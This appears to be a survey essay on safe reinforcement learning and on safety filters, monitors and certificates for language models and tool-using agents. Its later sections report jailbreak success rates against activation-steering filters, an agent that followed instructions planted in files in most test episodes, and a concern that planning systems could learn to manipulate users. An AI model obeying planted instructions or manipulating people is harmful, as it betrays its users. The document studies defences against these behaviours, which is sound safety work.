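Two of the papers also cite research on AI safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, when they call safety in reinforcement learning largely an open problem. Chow and colleagues also cite the agenda and chose a grid world because of the safety problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that DeepMind released in 2017. Both papers take their motivation from the safety literature and their mathematics from control theory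 and reinforcement learning.

### A slow start

Fifteen years passed between the 2002 paper and the work of Fisac's and Berkenkamp's teams. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists 27 studies that use Lyapunov functions without barrier functions. One dates from 2002, none from 2003 to 2014, six from 2015 to 2019, and 20 from 2020 or later. Its list of studies with barrier functions begins in 2019.

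A list like this is a rougher measure than citation counts by year and field. It leaves out papers that cite an idea without using it, and Kushwaha and Biron deliberately focused on recent work. Still, their selection probably doesn't explain all of the twelve-year gap, especially since they included the 2002 paper.

They also sort the Lyapunov studies by method. Only Perkins and Barto's paper has an agent switch among stabilising controllers, while four other studies treat a value function as a Lyapunov function. Later researchers evidently kept the general idea but not Perkins and Barto's design.

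Researchers kept working on safe learning in between, but with other tools. Fisac and colleagues describe two of these methods. Geibel and Wysotzki's, from 2005, weighed an agent's expected return against its risk of reaching an error state. Moldovan and Abbeel's, from 2012, required an exploring agent to keep a high enough chance of getting back to where it started.

Perkins and Barto's method was slow to gain a following, which counts against several simple explanations of the later success. They wrote for machine-learning researchers and published in one of that field's main journals. Barto had co-written the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton. The method accepted almost any learning algorithm, and in their experiments it often made learning faster. Lyapunov functions were already known in artificial intelligence, since researchers had used them in the 1980s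 to show that the computations of certain neural networks settle down.

The first of two changes by 2017 was that reinforcement learning could do more. Perkins and Barto had listed its successes as backgammon, job-shop scheduling, elevator dispatching and option pricing, which they described as areas where safety is no concern or is easy to achieve. Fisac's and Berkenkamp's teams both begin their papers with programs that had learned to play video games, and then ask why such methods hardly ever control physical machines. Many more people now had a learning program they wanted to use on a robot.

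The other change was statistical. Perkins and Barto's 2002 method required known dynamics. Berkenkamp and colleagues could drop that requirement because researchers had since bounded how far a Gaussian process can be from the function it estimates. The confidence intervals in Berkenkamp and colleagues' proof rely on results from 2012 and 2017, which were not available to Perkins and Barto.

### Weighing the possible causes

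The affiliations listed on the papers are weak evidence of who knew both fields, because they show where people worked, not what they had studied. Perkins and Barto were both in a computer science department. So were three of the four people on Berkenkamp's team, and the fourth, Angela Schoellig, worked at an institute for aerospace studies.

At a robotics conference in 2016, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Andreas Krause presented a method for tuning quadrotor controllers. That year they and a fourth co-author also presented an early version of their Lyapunov method at the main control conference. This version learned the region of attraction of a fixed policy. The version that also changes the policy followed at a machine-learning conference in 2017. Its proof combines a theorem from the control textbook with confidence intervals from optimisation research that Krause had co-written.

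The other teams had similar backgrounds. Claire Tomlin had co-written the 2005 paper on reachability as a game and a 2013 paper on controllers that learn a model while remaining provably safe. Yinlam Chow had published work on robot teams in a control journal in 2015 and had also worked on reinforcement learning with limits on risk.

Knowledge of both fields was probably necessary, since somebody had to notice which of a control theorem's assumptions a learner breaks. But the evidence for this is partly circular, because a paper that applies a control theorem to machine learning is bound to have authors who know some of each field. Knowledge of both fields also doesn't explain the timing, since Perkins and Barto already knew the control literature in 2002.

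Funding may have helped such teams form. Berkenkamp and colleagues thank a joint learning-systems centre of the Max Planck Society and ETH Zurich. Fisac and colleagues had grants from a US programme for cyber-physical systems, or software-controlled machines.

Control theory and reinforcement learning both compute value functions, so reinforcement learning can supply candidate Lyapunov functions. Its algorithms could also estimate the safety value function once Fisac and his co-authors had found a suitable Bellman equation in 2019. According to Kushwaha and Biron, treating the value function as a Lyapunov function is now more common than switching among controllers. The similarity also caused problems, because discounting can invalidate both the stability proof and the safe set.

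Fisac and colleagues set three requirements for any framework of this kind: high confidence in safety, minimal interference, and compatibility with any learning algorithm without modification. The last requirement lets researchers add protection while keeping the algorithm they prefer. Perkins and Barto had already met it in 2002, so it can't have been enough to make the transfer work. However, their agent had to use a new set of actions designed by a control engineer. A safety filter keeps the original actions, so it requires much less work from the user.

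Filters can appeal even to people who care only about reward. Kushwaha and Biron report that filters built on barrier functions typically reduced the samples needed to reach a safety threshold by 30 to 60% on an inverted pendulum and a car-following task. They report a reduction of 10 to 25% for methods that put the safety condition into the reward instead. These figures come from a few simple tasks, and the reviewers warn that replacing a learner's actions can bias its updates.

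People can see that a quadrotor has hit the floor without any statistical analysis, and Fisac and colleagues took advantage of this by filming flights with and without their confidence test. But Perkins and Barto, Berkenkamp and colleagues, and Chow and colleagues in their 2018 paper all reported only simulations, so researchers evidently did not need physical robots to take up the ideas. The simulated tasks, like the real quadrotor flights, have failures that are easy to define, such as a pendulum passing the angle beyond which it falls, and this may matter more than the hardware.

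**Code and solvers.** Berkenkamp and colleagues released a Python implementation of their algorithm and experiments. Reusable software has perhaps helped reachability even more, since a new method can often be used with an existing solver. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (Liu, Cho and Choi, 2026) presents a recent example of such a method.

In the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality, the dynamics $f$ appear only in a term called the Hamiltonian:

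$$H(x,p) = \max_u\; p^\top f(x,u)$$

Here $p$ is the slope of the safety value function, so $H$ is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise that function by moving the state. Liu and colleagues assume that the form of the equations is known but that some constants in them, such as a ratio of thrust to mass, are not. From a few short trajectories they estimate those constants, and then they replace the Hamiltonian with a cautious version:

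$$\hat H(x,p) = \max_u\; \big[\, m(x,u,p) - \beta\, s(x,u,p) \,\big]$$

where $m$ is the estimated value of $p^\top f$, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\beta$ sets the level of confidence. Suppose a falling quadrotor's upward acceleration at full thrust depends on one unknown constant, and the data put it at 4 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3. For 90% confidence $\beta$ is about 1.64, so the calculation uses 3.5 m/s². The stopping distance from 2 m/s then rises from 0.50 to 0.57 metres.

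The bound holds at all states at once with the chosen probability, whereas Fisac and colleagues' intervals held only state by state. This is possible because the same few constants govern the motion everywhere, but it requires the form of the equations to be right. Liu and colleagues meet all the conditions for a deliberate import because they credit the reachability literature, keep its theorem and say that they give up the assumption of known dynamics.

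They did not have to write a new solver. They used the established grid method for a system with two state variables and DeepReach for a simulated lunar lander with six. In the smaller problem, 20 noisy samples gave a safe set that lay inside the true one. When they left out the uncertainty term, the computed set included unsafe states. These tests are fairly easy, because the true constants in the smaller problem lay within the confidence region by design, and the starting estimate for the lander was centred on the true values.

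Machine-learning software has not always suited these methods. Kushwaha and Biron note that MuJoCo, a popular physics simulator, does not expose the symbolic equations that many certificates require. They recommend *Safe-Control-Gym*, from the University of Toronto's aerospace institute, which supplies the equations, lets users set constraints and disturbances, and includes conventional controllers for comparison.

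The Learning for Dynamics and Control conference, which brings the two fields together, first took place in 2019. By then the main papers were out or in preparation, so the conference can't have caused the transfer, though it may have helped keep the exchange going.

A handful of successes is not enough to establish which of these causes mattered. The papers became prominent because the transfer worked, and nobody has assembled a comparable set of failed attempts. Several of the conditions also arose within a few years of each other. The most useful comparison available, between 2002 and 2017, suggests that demand from deep reinforcement learning and better error bounds for learned models explain the timing, and that people who knew both fields made the transfer possible. This reading is reasonable, but it rests on one case, and other causes could have produced the same papers.

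### Simulations, laboratory robots and products

The methods have spread to many branches of engineering, but mostly in simulation. Kushwaha and Biron's tables give the test problems for the 27 Lyapunov studies and for another 27 that use barrier functions. The following count puts each study in the first row that fits:

| Test problem | Lyapunov functions | Barrier functions |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum or cart-pole | 5 | 3 |
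| General simulation suite, such as Gymnasium or Safety Gym | 6 | 10 |
| Grid world | 2 | 0 |
| Road vehicles or traffic | 3 | 4 |
| Power plants or grids | 2 | 1 |
| Other, including drones, boats and fluid flow | 9 | 9 |

Nearly half of the 54 studies used a pendulum, a cart-pole, a grid world or a general simulation suite. The tables mark only one test, on a Panda robot arm, as real.

That figure is too low. The table lists only MuJoCo for Chow and colleagues, although they also drove a real Fetch robot through an office in 2019. Several other entries name robots that exist as physical machines, including two four-legged models, but don't make clear whether the tests used the machine or a simulator. The column of test problems in the table of Lyapunov studies is even labeled "Simulation". Hardware tests are probably a minority, but their share can't be calculated from these tables.

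The count of papers may also overstate how many independent groups have adopted the reachability methods, because several researchers who lead later work had previously written papers with Tomlin. Jaime Fisac moved from Berkeley to Princeton, where his group developed the adversarial training and the driving filter. Somil Bansal wrote the DeepReach paper with Tomlin and then worked on the planner-based version with others. Sylvia Herbert and Jason Choi worked with Tomlin on a 2021 paper about larger systems. Herbert later combined reachability with barrier functions, and Choi co-wrote the 2026 lunar-lander study. Part of the spread therefore came from members of one research school setting up their own groups. The reinforcement learning studies in Kushwaha and Biron's tables come from a wider range of researchers, but most of these studies use Lyapunov or barrier functions without a reachability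 computation.

System size limits where engineers can apply the methods. Kushwaha and Biron estimate that checking a Lyapunov condition on a grid works up to about six to eight state variables, and that training on a solver's counterexamples rarely works beyond twelve. They put the limit for filters with hand-designed barrier functions at 20 to 30. Researchers have demonstrated neural certificates on benchmark tasks with about 50 to 100 state variables. In general, the methods that scale to the largest systems have the weakest guarantees.

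Companies have taken part in the research. The 2018 paper by Chow and colleagues gives Google Brain or DeepMind addresses for all four authors. Google lists the paper on its research site, and Meta also lists it. OpenAI built the 2019 benchmark for safe exploration, and the Toyota Research Institute took part in the study of human drivers. When the quadrotor framework appeared as a preprint in 2017, two of its six authors worked outside universities. Shahab Kaynama had joined Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian robot maker, and Jeremy Gillula had joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation.

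None of this shows that a company relies on the methods in a product. A listing on a research site shows only that a paper was published, and an author's new employer may have hired him for something else. The Fetch trial comes closest to field use, but it tested a policy trained in simulation.

Kushwaha and Biron describe possible and current applications in self-driving cars, drone fleets, insulin delivery, surgical robots, railways, satellites and power grids, but they do not identify a commercial product or deployed fleet in any of them. Some of their examples are explicitly proposals, such as barrier functions that would keep a surgical robot away from critical tissue. They consider power systems a promising application but found little research on it. Companies don't always publish the control methods they use, so there may be unreported uses. Kushwaha and Biron list partial observability,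 changes between training and operating conditions, and a lack of real-world validation among the remaining obstacles to deployment.

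## Safety filters for language models and AI agents

A conversation, like a physical system, can pass a point after which harm is hard to avoid. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. Telling the child to fetch a bowl does no immediate harm, but a few messages later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. It would be safer for the chatbot to ask for a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

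### A conversation as a game

Bajcsy and Fisac, who had both worked on filters for robots, describe such a conversation in terms of reachability analysis. The state is the AI's internal representation of the conversation so far, such as the list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. An action is the AI's next word or sentence, or an online operation such as a purchase. The dynamics describe how the representation changes after the AI's output and the user's response, so the user is part of the system. The failure set contains the representations that the AI classifies as indicating that the user may have suffered serious harm, such as injury or financial ruin.

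The user's response plays the part that the disturbance played for the quadrotor. The designer sets a limit $\hat A(z)$ on what the user might do when the state is $z$, and the safety value function assumes the worst response within that limit:

$$V(z) = \max_{a}\;\min_{r \in \hat A(z)}\;\min\left\{\, l(z),\; \mathbb{E}\,V(z') \right\}$$

Here $a$ is the AI's action, $r$ is the user's response and $l$ is the margin to failure. Under a very wide limit, the AI treats every user as reckless and becomes too cautious to be useful. A narrower limit could rule out, for example, a user who knowingly does what the AI has just warned against.

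The filter has a fallback policy that only tries to prevent harm. A monitor checks whether this policy could still keep the conversation safe after the AI's proposed output. If not, the filter replaces the output with the fallback policy's action. In a conversation about cooking, for example, the policy might add a warning about metal.

Bajcsy and Fisac state as a theorem that, with this arrangement, the AI's state never enters the failure set if the monitor is accurate and the conversation starts in a state that the monitor classifies as safe. This holds whatever the unfiltered AI proposes and whatever the user does within the limit. The argument is the same as for a robot, since the fallback policy can still avoid failure after every permitted output.

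But the theorem is about harm as the AI judges it. A chatbot may not notice that a remark has hurt someone, and would then still count the conversation as safe. The equation also averages over what the AI might observe next. A 90% chance of a margin of 1 and a 10% chance of a margin of −1 give an average of 0.8, which counts as safe. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, and warn that these leave room for rare disasters. They ran no experiments with the filter, although they show a few exchanges in which GPT-4 recognised kitchen hazards.

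### Training a guardrail to recover

A guardrail is a component that checks a language model's inputs or outputs during use. Most guardrails block whatever they classify as unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, point out that refusing can also be dangerous. If an AI agent is driving a car towards an obstacle and the guardrail blocks its steering command, the car hits the obstacle.

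Their own guardrail, ReGuard, also proposes a safe alternative. They tested it on three simulated tasks:

| Task | What the guardrail reads | Actions | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | A description of the car's position and heading, and of the distances to obstacles and road edges | Steer left, steer right or go straight | The car hits an obstacle or leaves the road |
| Shopping | A text version of the shop's web page | Change the contents of the cart | The cart costs more than $50 at checkout |
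| Advising a driver | The same description as for driving | A sentence of advice | The same as for driving |

The state is the guardrail's encoding of this text. A simulator supplies the dynamics and the margin to failure, so no classifier has to judge whether the text sounds dangerous. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge in the driving tasks, and the budget minus the cart total in the shop.

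ReGuard is a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a few additional weights trained by reinforcement learning. Like the network in the filter for racing drivers, it estimates the smallest future margin $Q(z,a)$ for each possible action $a$ in the encoded state $z$. Training uses the discounted safety Bellman equation that Fisac and others introduced for robots in 2019. The margin is computed from the simulator's true state, but the network sees only the text. If $Q$ is positive for the agent's proposed action, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the same network chooses a replacement. When the action is a whole sentence, the method adds $Q$ to the scores that the ordinary language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word), to keep the advice fluent.

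In the driving task, Pandya and colleagues first gave each method full control of the car, to see how well it could keep a car safe by itself:

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability policy that knows the exact coordinates | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Text policy trained on that policy's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Text policy trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
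| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the policy that knew the coordinates. The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of training on outcomes than for any limit of large models. The second row suggests that the quality of the training signal matters more than whether reinforcement learning is used.

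ReGuard's monitor was too optimistic. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery policy failed. Discounting pushes errors in this direction, as in the example of the unavoidable crash, but the team doesn't say how much it contributed here.

Pandya and colleagues then tested guardrails on three Llama agents with one, three and eight billion parameters. They compared ReGuard with LlamaGuard, a classifier of unsafe content that they retrained to predict whether the next step would end in failure. LlamaGuard has no recovery policy, so the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm. This produced the lowest failure rate, but the agents reached the goal no more often than they did without a guardrail. The team describes the low failure rate as a kind of cheating, because nobody can stop a real car just before a collision. ReGuard gave all three agents their highest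 success rate.

Adding a recovery policy improved LlamaGuard little, even when it was the policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs. LlamaGuard evaluates only one step ahead, so by the time it flags a danger, the car may be too close to turn away.

In the shopping task, too, an agent can reach a point where it can no longer succeed. One cart held seven items worth $469.89, and the agent could remove at most five before checkout. Three items each cost more than the whole budget, at $209.99, $101.99 and $68.50, so the agent could remove only two of the cheaper ones. An unguarded Llama agent used its first four removals on three cheaper items and one expensive one. With one removal left, it could not get within budget, and it checked out at $118.98. ReGuard finished at $40.94. Across eight starting carts, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven within budget, while the three unguarded Llama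 models each kept four or five. This is weak evidence because there were so few carts.

In the advice task, another language model played the driver. ReGuard received the correct steering direction from the policy that knew the coordinates, so it only had to persuade the driver to follow it. When ReGuard stepped in at dangerous moments, the share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, but 57.1% of the drives still failed. For this driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and put the direction in capital letters. These tactics are harmless here, but Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that systems that plan around people's reactions could also learn to manipulate them.

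The method needs a simulator that reports safety outcomes reliably, which many tasks lack, and each guardrail enforces one fixed rule. An alternative for physical machines is to have the language model only adjust goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable. Du and Chan (2026) survey such designs in *Large Language Models in the Loop* and call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

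### Forecasting offensive text from activations

Researchers usually have no simulator to predict the consequences of a chatbot's words, so some apply filters to a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it writes.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, take as the state $z_t$ the activations for the latest token at the model's twentieth layer. The dynamics are the model's own process of writing its most likely next token. The failure set comes from a classifier of offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets. If the classifier gives the text so far a probability $c$ of being offensive, the margin is $0.5 - c$. A small network then learns to predict the smallest margin between now and the end of the response:

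$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t}\; l(z_\tau)$$

Unlike a robot's safety value function, this one does not assume that the best action is taken. A negative value means that the model will write something offensive if nobody intervenes, but intervention may still help. When the value falls below a threshold, the filter tries small random changes to the activations and keeps the change with the highest predicted value.

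Karnik and Bansal tested the steering on prompts to which five open models had given offensive responses. With the filter, between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of the responses became inoffensive, compared with 12 to 40% and 17 to 48% for two earlier control-based methods. On average, the monitor gave a warning seven to ten tokens before the offensive text.

It also raised many false alarms. For Llama2-7B, it caught 98% of the offensive responses but flagged 25% of the inoffensive ones. About 14% of that model's responses on the main test set were offensive, so 1,000 responses would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones.

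The same classifier defined the failure set and scored the results, so the figures show how well the filter satisfies that classifier. Some of the new text is inoffensive but makes no sense. For example, steering changed a response that described sexual violence into a question about how it would feel to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

No theorem guarantees this filter's safety in practice. The value function is learned, and $z_t$ does not fully determine what comes next, because the activations of one token omit the stored record of earlier tokens that the model also uses. The method also assumes that the model always picks the most likely token, whereas chatbots often choose among several at random.

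### Barrier functions on activations

BarrierSteer, from Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, does not forecast the rest of the response. It trains a network $b$ to be positive for activations from safe responses and negative for those from unsafe ones, and uses this classifier as a barrier function. The state $h_t$ again consists of activations from the twentieth layer. For the dynamics, the method treats the change from one token to the next as a velocity $u$ that the filter can set freely. The fallback action is the velocity closest to the model's own that satisfies the barrier condition:

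$$\min_u\; \big\| u - (h_t - h_{t-1}) \big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(h_t)^\top u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0$$

A short formula gives the answer, so steering takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method.

Tran and colleagues prove that, under these simplified dynamics, activations inside the learned safe region stay there and activations outside it return, though the return can be slow. At the strength used in the main experiments, $\alpha = 0.01$, the theorem only guarantees that the distance below the boundary, as measured by $b$, halves about every 69 tokens, and a model could finish a harmful answer in that time. The theorem also describes each step of a real model only approximately, because the next activations come from the network itself and not from $u$.

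The measured results were much better than this guarantee. The table gives the percentage of attacks that obtained a harmful response. The first pair of columns averages over nine known types of attack that the team also used in training, but with different harmful requests. The second pair shows an attack that adapts to the defended model and was not used in training.

| Model | Known attacks, no filter | Known attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no filter | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
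|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The filter stopped nearly all of the known attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed. Most of the results support Tran and colleagues' conclusion that the filter preserves the models' usefulness, but Qwen's score on mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%.

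Stronger steering blocks more attacks but makes the model less useful. With $\alpha = 1$, the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen less than 3% of the time. The model also refused 77% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 28% without a filter, and its general-knowledge score fell from 56% to 38%.

Designers can also train separate barriers for different harms and merge them into one smooth function that is positive only if every barrier is positive. On Qwen, single barriers for 14 categories of harm reduced harmful responses from 22.8% to an average of 4.7%, and the merged barrier reduced them to 0.9%.

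### Keeping a distance from the limit

An ordinary barrier function lets a system come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error can push it across. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) combine a barrier function with a Lyapunov function to keep the system a fixed distance from the boundary. They model an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a continuous process with depth as time. The state consists of the positions of all the token representations. The filter applies its control to the first token, which influences the last one through the network's attention mechanism.

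A smooth classifier gives the last token a toxicity score, and the failure set consists of scores above a limit. Let $m$ be the limit minus the score, and let $\varepsilon$ be the clearance that the designer wants to keep. The barrier Lyapunov function is

$$W(m) = \ln\frac{m}{m - \varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $W$ is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 2.4 at 0.11 and 4.6 at 0.101, and it grows without bound as the clearance approaches 0.1. The filter keeps $W$ finite, so the clearance can never fall to 0.1.

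Singh and colleagues prove that the clearance never drops below its starting value or a chosen target, whichever is lower. The proof requires that the filter acts continuously, that its push has no size limit, and that the first token keeps its influence on the last. The clearance also must not shrink too fast at the start.

Their simulation used a transformer with two tokens, each moving on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an earlier barrier-function filter by Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada. Neither filter let the score cross the limit, but 1.3% of the runs came closer than the clearance of 0.1 that the theorem guarantees. The team suspects that the simulation's discrete time steps caused this, since the theorem assumes continuous control.

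The extra distance took 56 times as much control effort and helped less as disturbances grew. Under a small worst-case disturbance, the score crossed the limit in 18% of runs, compared with 55% for the earlier filter. When the disturbance doubled, those rates rose to 65% and 78%. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models.

### Proofs that depend on a classifier of harm

The theorems about activations guarantee only that the activations stay on the safe side of a learned boundary, not that the resulting text is harmless. If the classifier rates dangerous instructions as safe when they are worded calmly and politely, the model can write them and the proof still holds.

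Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only if the barriers capture the intended meaning of safety, and they do not offer a strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text. Karnik and Bansal say their method works with any classifier, so a broader one could replace theirs. Bajcsy and Fisac are more optimistic and expect the assurances to become stronger as AI models become more capable.

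Singh and colleagues show how to allow for the error introduced by replacing one classifier with another. Their theorem requires a smooth classifier, so the designer may have to replace a trusted classifier with a smooth substitute. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.03, a clearance of 0.1 on the substitute leaves at least 0.07 on the original. The calculation does not account for differences between the original classifier's scores and actual harm.

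These replies are fair, but the proofs are still weaker than their counterparts in robotics. An engineer can measure how far a robot drifts from its model and set the disturbance bound accordingly. The equivalent for a harm classifier would be its largest error over every text a language model could write. A test set shows only how often the classifier errs on the texts in the set, and attackers search for other texts that it misjudges. Some of the successful adaptive attacks on BarrierSteer may have exploited weak steering rather than a misjudged text, since stronger steering stopped most of them on Qwen. Pandya and colleagues avoid the classifier by measuring collisions and cart totals, but that requires a simulator.

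### A certificate for agents that use tools

Harm is easier to define when an agent can delete files or send payments. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) places a filter between the agent and its tools and limits the probability that the agent does something irreversible before its task ends.

The state is a short list of yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether a person has confirmed the change. An action is a type of tool call. The failure set contains the states in which an irreversible, harmful call has happened. The fallback action is to halt and hand control to a human.

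The dynamics are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each call. Nobody knows them exactly, so the method estimates them from logs of earlier runs and works out how wrong the estimates could be. If a call has $m$ possible outcomes and the logs contain $n$ uses of it in a given state, the total error in its estimated probabilities is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^m - 2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

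for all $R$ combinations of state and call at once, with probability $1-\delta$. Suppose there are 200 combinations, the call either works or goes wrong, and the designer wants 95% confidence. If it went wrong in 1% of 2,000 uses, the certificate has to allow for 5.7%. With 20,000 uses, it would allow for 2.5%. The designer must fix $n$ before looking at the logs, because the agent's earlier results influenced which calls it made.

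The certified risk then comes from a worst-case calculation, one call at a time:

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\;\max_{q \in C(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

Here $k$ is the number of calls left, $D(s)$ is the set of calls permitted in state $s$, and $C(s,a)$ contains all outcome probabilities that fit the logs. The risk is 1 in a failure state and 0 after a halt. The filter first permits every call, then forbids calls until the risk from the initial state is within the designer's budget.

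Baheri and Wei prove that, with the chosen confidence, no agent behind the filter can exceed the certified risk, even one that tries to cause harm. A company could therefore replace its language model without computing a new certificate, as long as the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same.

On a small grid, where known probabilities made it possible to calculate the true risk, the certificate's upper bound on risk was 7.2% and the true worst case was 0.9%. The true risk was within the certified bound in all 200 repetitions of the procedure, each using an independent set of logs.

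A simulated file system provided a harder test, because its logs came from 4,000 runs of a careful scripted agent that never approached the dangerous calls. A filter that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The new method, which assumes the worst about calls absent from the logs, stopped that agent while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of state and call. A simpler rule that forbade every rarely seen call was just as safe but forbade 80% of the combinations.

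The team then tested seven setups for 150 episodes each: the scripted agent, and three Qwen2.5 language models at two levels of randomness. In 39 of each 150 episodes, a file contained planted instructions to do something harmful. Without the filter, the share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7% across the setups. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, which puts the average rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

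Without a filter, the largest model followed the planted instructions in 31 of the 39 episodes. The filter blocked the harmful call in all 39, and the model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without the filter. In the less random setting, the middle-sized model's task completion rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the filter, because after a blocked call the model went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, in the same setting, always began with a forbidden call and never completed a task.

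These results depend on the engineer's choice of facts and possible outcomes. If the list of outcomes for a call omits one that can happen, the guarantee fails. The listed facts must also contain everything from the agent's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei use the logs to test for this. When they deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven combinations it could check. Passing the test does not prove that the facts are sufficient, and small violations add up. If the history shifts the outcome probabilities by a total of 0.01 per call, the risk over ten calls can rise by up to five percentage points, which was the entire risk budget in the file-system test.

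The proof also assumes that the environment responds to a call the same way whichever agent makes it. A file system does, but a person may respond differently to messages from a more persuasive model, and the old certificate would then no longer apply.

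## Why alignment research made little use of these methods

Alignment researchers knew about reachability analysis by 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning and pointed to tools from control theory for three of them. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to clean.

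### Control theory in the agendas

Two of their proposals for safe exploration together describe a safety filter. *Bounded exploration* lets an agent act freely inside a region that the designer knows is safe. *Trusted policy oversight* allows an action only if a trusted policy could recover from it, so a quadrotor may dive as long as it can still pull out in time. Amodei and colleagues relate bounded exploration to H-infinity control, which designs controllers for the worst disturbance, and to "regional verification", a method that Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake published in a robotics journal in 2012. Steinhardt was also one of the agenda's six authors, so at least one of them had worked on such methods himself.

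Reachability also comes up in Amodei and colleagues' discussion of side effects. They considered penalising a robot for how much it changes its surroundings compared with doing nothing. But doing nothing can be dangerous, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box, so they suggested starting from a safe but mediocre policy and improving it. They noted that this resembles reachability analysis.

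They also thought reachability could supply a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions, but knew of no work that combined it with a way to detect them. Fisac and colleagues published such a combination the following year, and its confidence test kept their quadrotor out of the fan's airflow.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) praised the formal verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but said that such verification is "often not feasible" for modern machine learning. That was a fair judgement at the time. Verifiers have since improved, but the certificates they check are still far smaller than a language model.

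Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) took a similar view in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They called research on adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts to a system that is not fully known, "highly relevant". But they thought it had the same difficulties as verifying any learning agent. The designer only partly knows the environment, and the statistical guarantees for learning algorithms require impractically large samples.

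A safety theorem has the general form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$." For a quadrotor, $\phi$ includes the dynamics and the disturbance bound, and $\psi$ is that the vehicle never enters the failure set. A system with a valid proof can still do harm if $\phi$ is false or $\psi$ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner that must pick up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. An engineer can often measure how far reality departs from $\phi$, but no proof can show that $\psi$ captures what people want.

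More recent agendas are hard to count as separate opinions because they draw on many of the same people and documents. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combines proposals from the International AI Safety Report with about a dozen other frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stephen Clare contributed to its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and co-wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* with Bengio and colleagues. Because of this overlap, a topic that gets little space in one of these documents may also get little in the others.

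### How experts rated control theory

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) measured opinion more directly in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the broad categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. A high importance score meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of an AI disaster with more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A high tractability score meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying their average scores for importance and tractability.

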